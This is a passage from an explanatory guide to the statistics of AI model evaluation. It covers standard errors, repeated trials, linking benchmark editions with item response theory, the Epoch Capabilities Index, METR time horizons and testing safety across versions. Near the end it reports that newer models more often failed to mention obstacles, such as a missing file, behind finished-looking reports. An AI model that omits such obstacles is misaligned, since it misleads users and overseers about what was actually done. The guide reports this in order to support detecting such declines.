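| 4 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Four trials on each of 198 items make 792 trials per model. Spending them on 792 different items instead would lower the smallest significant gap to 2.9 points, compared with 3.7. This holds in general. For a fixed number of trials $N=nK$, the formula becomes:

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{K\,V_{\text{items}}+V_{\text{answers}}}{N}$$

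The error is smallest when $K$ is 1, so a tester with unused items of equal quality should run those before repeating any. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 items, so repeats are the only option once all of them have been run. Repeats can still help a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that telling two typical models apart takes a gap of 11 points without pairing or repeats, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both.

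Repeats are even more useful for comparing versions of one model, because the same items tend to be hard for each version. Wang examined two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and found that on SWE-bench Verified the error from items was about a sixth of the error from answers. Averaging 36 answers per item would reduce the total error to about a quarter of what it is with one answer per item.

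Two common shortcuts understate the standard error. Eight trials on 198 items produce 1,584 results, and treating these as 1,584 separate items gives a standard error of 1.1 points. If items and answers contribute equally to the variance of a single trial, the correct figure is 2.2. The other shortcut measures only how much the score changes from run to run, which leaves out the error from the choice of items. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's published intervals for this omission.

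Lowering the temperature isn't a good substitute for repeats either. In one of Miller's examples, setting it to zero removes the variation in answers but triples the variance from items. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the error came from items at a temperature of 0.2 and from variation in answers at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. The higher temperature is preferable because repeats can average away the error from variation in answers. For a multiple-choice test without written reasoning, Miller recommends scoring the probability the model gives to the right letter, which eliminates this error without any repeats.

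Repeats also measure consistency, which extra items can't do. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who ran each task five times point out that two models with equal accuracy can fail in different ways. If a model fails the same tasks every time, a company can avoid giving it those tasks, but the company can't plan around failures that change from run to run.

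### When items are related

The formulas so far assume that each item is an independent draw. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, translate one problem into several languages, or take several software faults from the same repository. A model that misreads a passage may then miss every question about it. Miller recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, allowing for such groups. The last column is the number of independent questions that would give the same error:

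| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple SE | Corrected SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |

To correct for groups, a tester can use a bootstrap, which draws whole groups at random, with replacement, thousands of times and measures how much the score varies. To compare two models, the tester does the same with the differences between their scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also corrects for groups, treating all paraphrases of a question as one group.

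Other omissions can matter just as much. The same paper cites research by Solomon Messing that found standard errors in typical testing pipelines to be 40 to 60% too small. An interval reported as 6 points either way should then be 10 to 15 points either way. Memory limits and faults at the hosting company also add error that none of these formulas include.

### Comparing many models

A ranking of 20 models contains 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally good and each pair had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 9 or 10 pairs would appear to differ on average.

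Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. For each of the 190 pairs, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models were equal. The tester then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/190, the next below 0.05/189, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold and accepts only the gaps before it. For the models on GPQA-Diamond, the first threshold requires a gap of about 11 points instead of 6.

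The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that pass, which suits a first look at many models. A tester can also limit the comparisons to a few chosen before the run. A developer who compares a new model only with its predecessor and three rivals makes four comparisons, and the strictest threshold is then a gap of about 7.5 points.

Chandrahas applied Holm's method to nine models' MMLU scores from Meta's report on Llama 3. Each score covers 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs:

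- GPT-3.5 Turbo led Llama 3 8B by 1.3 points.
- Llama 3 70B led Nemotron-4 340B by 1.0 point.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points.

Meta published no results for individual questions, so Chandrahas had to treat the scores in each pair as independent. If their correlation were 0.5, all three gaps would be statistically significant. But it's unclear from the report whether every score came from the same test harness, and a small difference in protocol could easily account for a one-point gap.

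### Accuracy on these items and on items like them

In February 2026, NIST published a report on the statistics of benchmarks, NIST AI 800-3. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish between two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact items in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the items that could have been in the test. The average score estimates both, but with different errors:

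$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}}=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{nK}}\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalized}}=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{items}}+V_{\text{answers}}/K}{n}}$$

If items and answers again contribute equally to the variance, eight trials per item give the model with 77% on GPQA-Diamond a standard error of 0.7 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.2 points for generalized accuracy. A difference between two models can therefore be significant for these 198 questions but not for similar questions in general.

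Benchmark accuracy is enough for a company that wants to automate a fixed list of 200 jobs, but to claim that one model is better at science, you need generalized accuracy. That claim also assumes the items are representative, which you can't check with a formula. Experts write and select the items, so the items aren't a random sample of science questions.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual exam). They compared simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together. In a simple version, the probability $P_{ij}$ that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly depends on the model's ability $\theta_i$ and the item's difficulty $b_j$:

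$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=\theta_i-b_j$$

According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, a well-specified mixed model and the simple average give similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed model's intervals are narrower. The mixed model also provides information about the items. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 AI models, and question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. An item that is unexpectedly hard or easy may have a wrong answer key.

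The method can also help a tester choose between adding items and adding repeats. A group of models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently, but their success varied more from one table question to another. Extra items would therefore help more with the tables, while extra repeats would help more with the fallacies.

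The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that item difficulties follow a bell curve, that trials are independent once ability and difficulty are known, and that the same items are hard for every model. A model with unusual strengths would violate the last assumption. NIST notes that testers can check some of the assumptions against the data.

For two models and several hundred items, the paired formula is usually the better choice because it needs only a spreadsheet and no assumptions about how item difficulties are distributed. A mixed model is worth the effort when the tester is analysing many models together or wants to know which items give unusual results. It can also help with very small samples, although its assumptions are hardest to check there.

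### What trials cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 trials cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The Harbor study cost more than $300,000 for about 318,000 trials, or at least 94 cents each. Adding one model to the Harbor study, with two scaffolds and three trials per task, would take 39,762 trials and cost roughly $37,500 at that study's average price.

Few models cost close to the average to test. Shi and colleagues report that the five less capable models cost a third to a half as much per trial as the three flagships. At that ratio, adding a flagship would cost about $55,000 to $64,000, and adding a less capable model about $21,000 to $27,000. In the study by Kapoor and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents.

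The table shows what it costs to run each of several agent benchmarks once. The Harbor-Index figures are from Shi and colleagues, and the rest are from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face article by the EvalEval Coalition, a research group that promotes sharing test results.

| Benchmark | One run covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench airline | 50 customer-service tasks | $0.31–$180 |
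| Harbor-Index | 82 difficult tasks of many kinds | $4–$293 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software faults | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The scaffold accounts for much of the range in cost. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse reached 40% for $1,577, while GPT-5 with SeeAct reached 42% for $171. Grading can also be expensive. PaperBench's standard grader costs $66 per paper, but grading with OpenAI's o1 would cost about $830.

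Hugging Face calculates that eight trials per task would raise the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. The extra $280,000 would add less precision than one might expect, because several of the benchmarks are small. CORE-Bench Hard, for example, has 45 tasks. If a model scores 50% and half of the variance comes from the tasks, eight trials narrow its interval from 15 points either way to 11. A paired comparison of two models gains more, with its interval narrowing from about 15 points either way to 8, if the error from tasks is half the error from answers. Repeats do reveal unreliable agents. Hugging Face cites a tau-bench result in which success fell from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row.

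Costs also change from year to year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with token counts from Epoch AI's tests on GPQA-Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a mock mathematics exam. The price of reaching a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold per year, but the cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Across all models, average testing costs stayed level or rose.

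The evidence for the increase is thin because the paper's regressions use only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The decline on SWE-bench Verified is also uncertain, since its 90% interval includes no decline. Still, a programme that always tests the newest flagship shouldn't count on falling token prices to reduce its bill. If testing the best model costs $200 this year, next year's test would cost between $600 and $3,600 at those growth rates.

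### Shortening a benchmark

Large savings are possible on question-and-answer tests. Hugging Face describes research that cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while nearly preserving the ranking. tinyBenchmarks estimated MMLU scores to within about 2% using 100 of the test's 14,000 questions. It used item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for each question's difficulty. Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten. Keeping only tasks with a 30 to 70% success rate in earlier attempts reduced the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

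Shi and colleagues' results look more promising. They found that three representative tasks per benchmark were enough to reproduce the ranking of their 16 combinations of model and scaffold, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 across 52 benchmarks. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.) The correlation was 0.99 for WideSearch, whose tasks test similar abilities, but only 0.75 for CyberGym, whose tasks are more varied.

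Even with a rank correlation of 0.92, a typical combination among the 16 is about two places from its position on the full benchmark. At 0.75, it is more than three places off. The ranking is also easier to recover here because the models vary widely in ability, from GPT-5-nano up. A buyer choosing between closely matched models, such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, needs far more tasks.

Entire benchmarks can be redundant too. Shi and colleagues selected 12 of their 54 benchmarks so that each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. Such a subset is useful for deciding what to run first, but at a correlation of 0.7, a model's predicted rank is typically off by three or four places. Difficulty was a poor guide to which benchmarks added information. BigCodeBench is hard, but its results were largely predictable from the other benchmarks. Results on tests of specialised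 skills, such as FinanceAgent, were difficult to predict.

A subset of items that ranks past models well can fail to rank new ones. Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy items that every past model solved, 30 medium ones that some solved, and 30 hard ones that none did. Only the medium items help to rank the past models, so a tester keeps ten of those. Two new models then solve every easy and medium item, but one also solves 5 hard items and the other solves 20. They score 75% and 90% on the full benchmark, but both score 100% on the ten-item subset.

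New models may also have different strengths from earlier ones. If earlier models were good at both algebra and geometry or at neither, a few algebra items would predict their geometry scores, but not those of a model trained mainly on algebra. Shi and colleagues cite research showing that predictions from subsets of items become much less accurate for models stronger than those used to choose the items. Other research they cite found that very short benchmarks often can't rank similar models. Once a benchmark is long enough to do so, randomly chosen items work about as well as carefully chosen ones.

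A short benchmark can also rank models correctly without measuring their level of ability. If every model scores 20 points lower on it than on the full benchmark, the ranking stays the same even though every score is wrong. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack needs more than a ranking, since the best of ten models may be unable to, or all ten may be able to. A random sample of items avoids this bias, but its scores have a larger standard error than those from the full benchmark.

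Safety tests for rare behaviour are especially hard to shorten. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of trials, a tester needs 299 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Benchmarks with harder tasks need large samples too. Wang accepts a sample of one when a model solves an important open problem, because such a success is so unlikely beforehand. But once models solve some of a benchmark's tasks and fail others, the usual standard errors apply.

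Short benchmarks are still useful for repeated checks, such as the daily test by Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, and for deciding which models to test in full. Any subset needs a trial on models whose results were not used to choose its items. The tester can choose items using older models' results, then check whether scores on those items predict newer models' full scores.

### Splitting a budget

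Suppose a tester has $20,000 for a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, and a trial costs $2. The budget covers 10,000 trials. Assume that the models score around 50%, that their results correlate at 0.5, and that the error from items is half the error from answers. Each row of the table uses the whole budget:

| Models | Items | Trials per item | Smallest significant gap, one planned comparison | Same, strictest Holm threshold for all pairs |
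|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 1 | 4.4 points | 8.2 points |
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 5.9 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 500 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 500 | 4 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The second row is worse than the first at the same price, because it repeats 100 items and leaves 400 others unused. Dropping models helps most when the tester wants to compare every pair, because it frees money for more repeats and leaves fewer pairs to compare.

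A tester who starts with 20 candidates but cares mainly about the best few can work in stages:

1. **Pilot.** Run 30 items five times each on two models, for $600. This gives a rough estimate of the price per trial and of how much error comes from items and from answers.
2. **Screen.** Run 100 randomly chosen items once on all 20 models, for $4,000. A gap between two models has a standard error of about 5 points at this stage, so keep any model within about 10 points of the leader.
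3. **Test in full.** If five models remain, run all 500 items three times on each, for $15,000. The smallest significant gap for a planned comparison is then 3 points. If more models remain, reduce the number of repeats before the number of items.
4. **Keep the stages separate.** Leave the screening trials out of the final scores, as with tuning items, so that no model keeps the benefit of a lucky screening.

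This plan leaves $400 for trials that fail because of infrastructure faults. If the pilot shows that answers hardly vary, one trial per item is enough for the full test, and the savings can pay for new items or more models. A regulator who wants to know how capable one model is can skip the screening and spend most of the money on items, repeating some of them enough times to measure consistency.

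## Following improvement across versions and sizes

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get almost every item right. Their scores bunch together near the top, so further improvement hardly shows, and running more trials doesn't help. Shi and colleagues found that leading models scored above 90% on 13 of the 54 benchmarks in the Harbor study, including GPQA-Diamond. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

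Very hard tasks are as uninformative as very easy ones. In the Harbor study, 22.0% of tasks had an average success rate above 90% and 14.6% had one below 10%, so more than a third of the tasks did little to distinguish the models.

A tester can replace the easy items with harder ones, but then this year's scores and last year's come from different tests. If a model scored 73% on the old edition and its successor scores 50% on the new one, those scores alone don't show whether the successor is better.

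### Putting two editions on one scale

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates a model's ability $\theta$ from an item's difficulty $b$, as the mixed models in NIST's report do. It can also give each item a discrimination $a$, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. With $a=1$ for every item, an old edition of difficulty 0 and a new edition of difficulty 2 give these scores:

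| Model's ability | Old edition | New edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |

A model of ability 1 scores 73% on the old edition and 27% on the new one. If its successor, of ability 2, takes only the new edition, it scores 50%, which looks like a 23-point drop from the earlier model's 73% even though the successor is better. The table also shows saturation in the old edition, where going from ability 3 to 4 adds only 3 points, compared with 15 on the new one.

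The tester has to estimate the abilities and difficulties from the answers, which determine only the differences between them. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. Two editions analysed separately therefore have unrelated zero points. Connecting them is called linking, and it requires something that appears in both editions.

One way to compare models across editions of a test is to run an old model on the new edition. If an old model with ability 1 scores 27%, the new edition has difficulty 2, and a new model that scores 50% has ability 2. With 100 items, the 27% has a standard error of 4.4 points, which makes the difficulty uncertain by about 0.2. This error shifts every new model's estimated ability by the same amount, so testing more new models doesn't reduce it, but re-running more old ones does.

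The other way is to keep some items in both editions. Their difficulties then give the conversion:

$$\theta_{\text{old scale}}=A\,\theta_{\text{new scale}}+B$$

Suppose the common items have an average difficulty of 0.8 on the old scale and −0.4 on the new one, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.8. Then $A$ is 1.0/0.8 = 1.25, and $B$ is 0.8 + 1.25 × 0.4 = 1.3. A new model with ability 0.6 on the new scale has ability 1.25 × 0.6 + 1.3 = 2.05 on the old one.

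Linking is easier with AI models than with people in one respect, because the same models can answer every item, while few exam candidates can. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used this to analyse a large benchmark in separate pieces and join the results. The advantage lasts only while the old models remain available.

### Weak links

Common items stop working as a link if their difficulty changes. Suppose 4 of 20 have leaked into the training data of newer models, making each of the 4 easier for those models by 2 units. The average difficulty of the 20 falls by 0.4. With $A=1$, the conversion counts that fall as a gain in ability and adds an extra 0.4 to every new model's estimate, enough to raise a predicted 50% to 60%. A tester can check for this by plotting each common item's old difficulty against its new one, then remove any item whose difficulty has fallen much more than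 the rest.

There are two main ways to carry a scale forward as items come and go. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues describe one in *Growing Pains*, where they borrow a method called fixed-parameter calibration from educational testing:

1. Estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the first dataset's items from the answers of many reference models.
2. Choose about 100 varied items as anchors and freeze their values.
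3. When a new dataset arrives, estimate its items' values without changing the frozen ones, then choose anchors from it too.
4. Give each new model only the anchors, and predict its score on everything else.

The usual alternative to freezing old values is to re-estimate everything whenever a dataset is added, which changes the ability estimates for old models. Habba and colleagues tried both methods on results from 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 428 models on MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, frozen values predicted full scores to within 2 to 3 points, about as well as re-estimating everything, and no old model had to be run again.

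A random sample of the same size ranked models almost as well as the frozen anchors. Its rank correlation with the full leaderboard was 0.91, against 0.94 for the anchors, and on MMLU both reached 0.98. The method's main benefit is therefore a fixed scale. The experiment added datasets in random order, but in a real programme each new dataset tends to be harder and each new model stronger, which makes the scale harder to keep fixed.

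Freezing an item's values assumes that the item never becomes easier. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) relies on a weaker assumption. It analyses each period separately and links the periods through the common items as a group, so drifts in opposite directions can cancel out. It also gives more weight to items with more answers and drops those whose estimates haven't settled. But leaks make all the affected items easier, so those drifts won't cancel.

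The small number of models is a further difficulty. A school exam may have thousands of candidates and fifty questions, while a benchmark may have thousands of questions and only twenty models, several of them closely related. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ask in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* whether the standard methods work on data so different from human test results. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Habba and colleagues got unstable results with 25 reference models and reliable ones only with about 100. A programme that tests 20 models can still link whole benchmarks, but it should put little trust in its difficulty estimates for single items.

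Ability estimates also need a correction for guessing. On a four-option exam, a model of ability 1 facing items of difficulty 2 would score about 45%, because it would correctly guess a quarter of the items it can't solve. A tester who used the formula above without allowing for guesses would estimate its ability at 1.8.

The formula also gives each model a single ability, which is a fair approximation for many purposes. Shi and colleagues found that one common factor explained most of the variation in scores across the 54 Harbor benchmarks. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found clear exceptions. Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. If a new edition contains more coding tasks, Claude will rise relative to Gemini even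 though neither model has changed. Habba and colleagues avoid some of this problem by giving each model several abilities, but this requires estimating more values.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, each model has one ability, and the model's expected score depends on all three. A benchmark that is saturated for today's models still helps to place older ones, and models with scores on both old and new benchmarks connect the two. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers only about a fifth of the possible pairs.

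Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together whenever it adds data, so an old model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. If someone corrects one of GPT-5's results, the two fixed scores stay the same and the other models' scores change. Anyone citing an ECI value therefore also needs the date of the estimate. The two fixed models also kept the scale in place when Epoch AI replaced its original fitting method in 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains this change as a way to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

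Epoch AI tests many old models itself, although they can stay in the index without new runs. Its benchmarking hub covers old and new models, small and large, according to *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025). These runs use the Inspect harness, an empty system prompt and each provider's default temperature. The index also includes scores from developers and outside leaderboards, which don't always use the same scaffold for every model.

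Mixing scores from different sources can affect the index. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. The effect of a 10-point difference depends on the benchmark's slope. On WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08, scores rise gradually over a wide range of ability, and going from 55% to 65% would correspond to 5 ECI points, compared with 2 on ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21. The effect on a model's final score is smaller, since the index requires results from at least four benchmarks. Still, 5 points is about four months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the leading models after September 2024.

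### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability in human working time. It pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate at different task lengths to find the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the two hours refers to how long the task takes people.

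Within one edition of the suite, METR keeps the tasks and their human times the same for every model, but not the scaffold. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes choosing a suitable scaffold for each model on a small development set, then running every task in the main set six times. The series is therefore closer to the best-effort comparison than to the common one.

In January 2026 METR changed both its tasks and its software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, with 73 additions, 15 removals and 53 revisions, and that Inspect replaced the in-house harness Vivaria. METR re-ran 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out others because they were no longer available, needed a heavily altered scaffold, or had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. Five of the re-run models show what happened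 (horizons in minutes):

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Each change is within the old margin of error, but together they make the trend steeper. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old suite, and it is 61 times on the new suite. The two models came out 877 days apart, so the doubling time between them drops from 188 days to 148, though neither model changed. Across all models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

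METR could trace the cause because it had changed one thing at a time on some models. It ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses, and two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with Vivaria. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons with either harness. METR concluded that the new harness explained a fairly small share of the shift, and that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Without the re-runs, readers would have seen progress speed up by a fifth without being able to tell that the tasks were responsible.

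The new suite soon became too easy as well. By May 2026, METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it published results on a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. January's estimate was 131 days (4.3 months), or 89 days (2.9 months) for models since 2024 alone. The starting date and the choice of tasks each change the doubling time by more than the difference between 4.3 and 3.6 months, so that difference doesn't establish that progress has accelerated.

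Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR treats those times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error that makes every task seem 30% shorter lowers all the horizons together without changing their growth rate. The growth rate would change if an error affected long tasks more than short ones. This is a real possibility, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in January's suite and estimated the rest.

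Increasing a model's time horizon by the same factor may also require different gains in ability, depending on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied item response theory to 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour, so some of the fast growth between them may have occurred because tasks in the 2-to-30-minute range differ little in difficulty.

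The November update also included more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable software tasks can't be applied to such open-ended work.

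### Artificial Analysis's numbered indexes

Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, takes a simpler approach and gives each index a version number. Version 2.1 of its Decision Index, for models that choose among fixed options, is a weighted average of six tests. A document-reading test counts for 30%, a tool-use test for 10%, and the other four for 15% each. Three of the six tests have their own version numbers. Artificial Analysis runs every test itself, so the index doesn't mix results from different sources as the ECI does.

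Within one version of the assessment, the tests and weights are the same for every model. Scores from different versions can't be converted into each other, because a weighted average contains no estimate of difficulty. An old model can appear in a new version only if someone runs it on every test that changed. New weights alone can reverse a ranking. For example, if model A scores 80 on documents and 60 on everything else, and model B scores 65 and 68, B leads by about a point when documents count for 30% of the total, but A leads by 3.5 points when they count for 50%.

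A numbered index suits a buyer comparing this month's models, but the ECI's approach is better for following a trend over several years. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all past models on one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Linking avoids this problem by letting each benchmark count most for the models it can still separate.

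When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, the same as METR's 131 days. But the conversion was fitted to METR's own horizons, so the two measures aren't independent and some agreement was guaranteed. The more useful result is that Ho and colleagues could predict horizons from the benchmark scores fairly well ($R^2=0.85$), which suggests that both series track much the same ability.

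### Comparing sizes

To measure the effect of size, a tester needs models that differ only in size. EleutherAI built the Pythia family for this kind of research in 2023. Its eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, in the same order, so if the largest model does better on a test, different training data can't be the reason.

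Even Pythia shows the effect of size only for a fixed amount of training text, which is about 4,300 tokens per parameter for its smallest model and 25 for its largest. A developer with a fixed computing budget would train the small model on far more text than the large one, and might find a smaller gap between their scores. Pythia models are also weak by current standards, and every size would score near zero on many recent benchmarks.

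In some model families, the larger models are also trained on more data. According to Meta's paper on the first LLaMA models, the two smaller sizes were trained on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. Part of the rise in MMLU scores from LLaMA 7B to 65B is therefore due to the extra data.

Models in a commercial family differ in many more ways. Developers rarely publish the sizes, and they may train a small model on a larger one's outputs or give it different data. Reasoning settings also differ. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano at high effort has an ECI of 138.8 and solves 8% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an ECI of 142.0 and solves 19%. Size, training and effort all contribute to the difference, in unknown proportions. Customers can still use the results to see what each product can do at its price, which is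 usually what they want to know.

Such families can also show how fast small models improve. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, has an ECI of 136.6, with a 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0. GPT-5 nano passed that score within 11 months. The two models need not be the same size or share a training method, because the comparison is between what was available at the small end of the range on each date.

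Raw scores can make steady growth look sudden. Suppose ability rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in parameters, from 0 at 100 million to 3 at 100 billion. On a test with difficulty 3 and discrimination 2, models of these four sizes would score 0.2%, 2%, 12% and 50%. Someone who had tested only the first three might think the fourth could not do the task. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) instead combines item response theory with scaling laws, the formulas that predict performance from size or computing power. Once many models have answered the items, a new model needs to answer only some of them, which makes it practical to test more sizes.

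The same curve shows where a larger model is worth paying for. Shi and colleagues compared the three flagship models in their study with the five less capable ones. The flagships' advantage was small on the easiest and hardest tasks and peaked on tasks the average run solved 30 to 70% of the time. A company whose tasks are mostly easy would gain little from a flagship. A benchmark of easy tasks would also understate the gap between sizes.

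Formatting affects the lowest scores most. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA-Diamond for an answer in the wrong format. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. If a larger or newer model scores 40%, some of the 25-point gain comes from putting answers in the required format. Regrading the saved answers with a more lenient format rule would show how much.

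### Safety declines between versions

A developer who compares two versions on many safety tests can miss a serious decline on some tests by looking only at the average. Suppose there are 20 tests, and the new version's failure rate is 1 percentage point lower on 18 of them and 10 points higher on the other two. The average failure rate rises by 0.1 points, which looks like no change.

OpenAI found a similar pattern in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who gets a finished-looking report from a model that never found the data is worse off than before, even if the model did better on other tests.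 Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Customers who use the models without Codex don't get those instructions, so testers need to measure the models both with and without them.

To catch such declines, a tester can judge each test separately against a limit chosen in advance, the largest increase in failures that would be acceptable. Both versions run in the same week on the same items, and the tester calculates a 95% interval for the increase:

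| Interval for the increase in failures | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely below the limit | Pass, and record any small increase |
| Includes both zero and the limit | Undecided, so run more trials |
| Entirely above zero and reaches the limit | Flag as a decline |

Suppose the limit is 2 points, and failures rise from 4% to 8%. With 300 independent trials of each version, the interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points, and the test flags a decline. With 100 trials of each, it runs from −2.6 to 10.6, which is inconclusive. The second result is compatible with failures having more than tripled, though many testers would report it as "no significant change". To pass, the whole interval must stay below 2 points, which takes about 740 trials of each version if both fail in exactly 4% of them. Pairing the results item by item usually reduces the number of trials needed.

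With 20 independent tests and no real changes, the chance of at least one false flag would be up to about 40%. Strict corrections such as Holm's would lower that chance but make real declines harder to detect. When a second run is inexpensive, it is better to repeat each flagged test with fresh trials and see whether the change appears again.

Some declines need other checks:

- **Slow slides.** If each version may be 1 point worse than the last, five updates can add 5 points without a single flag. The tester should also compare every version with one fixed reference version, or with its saved results if the developer has retired it.
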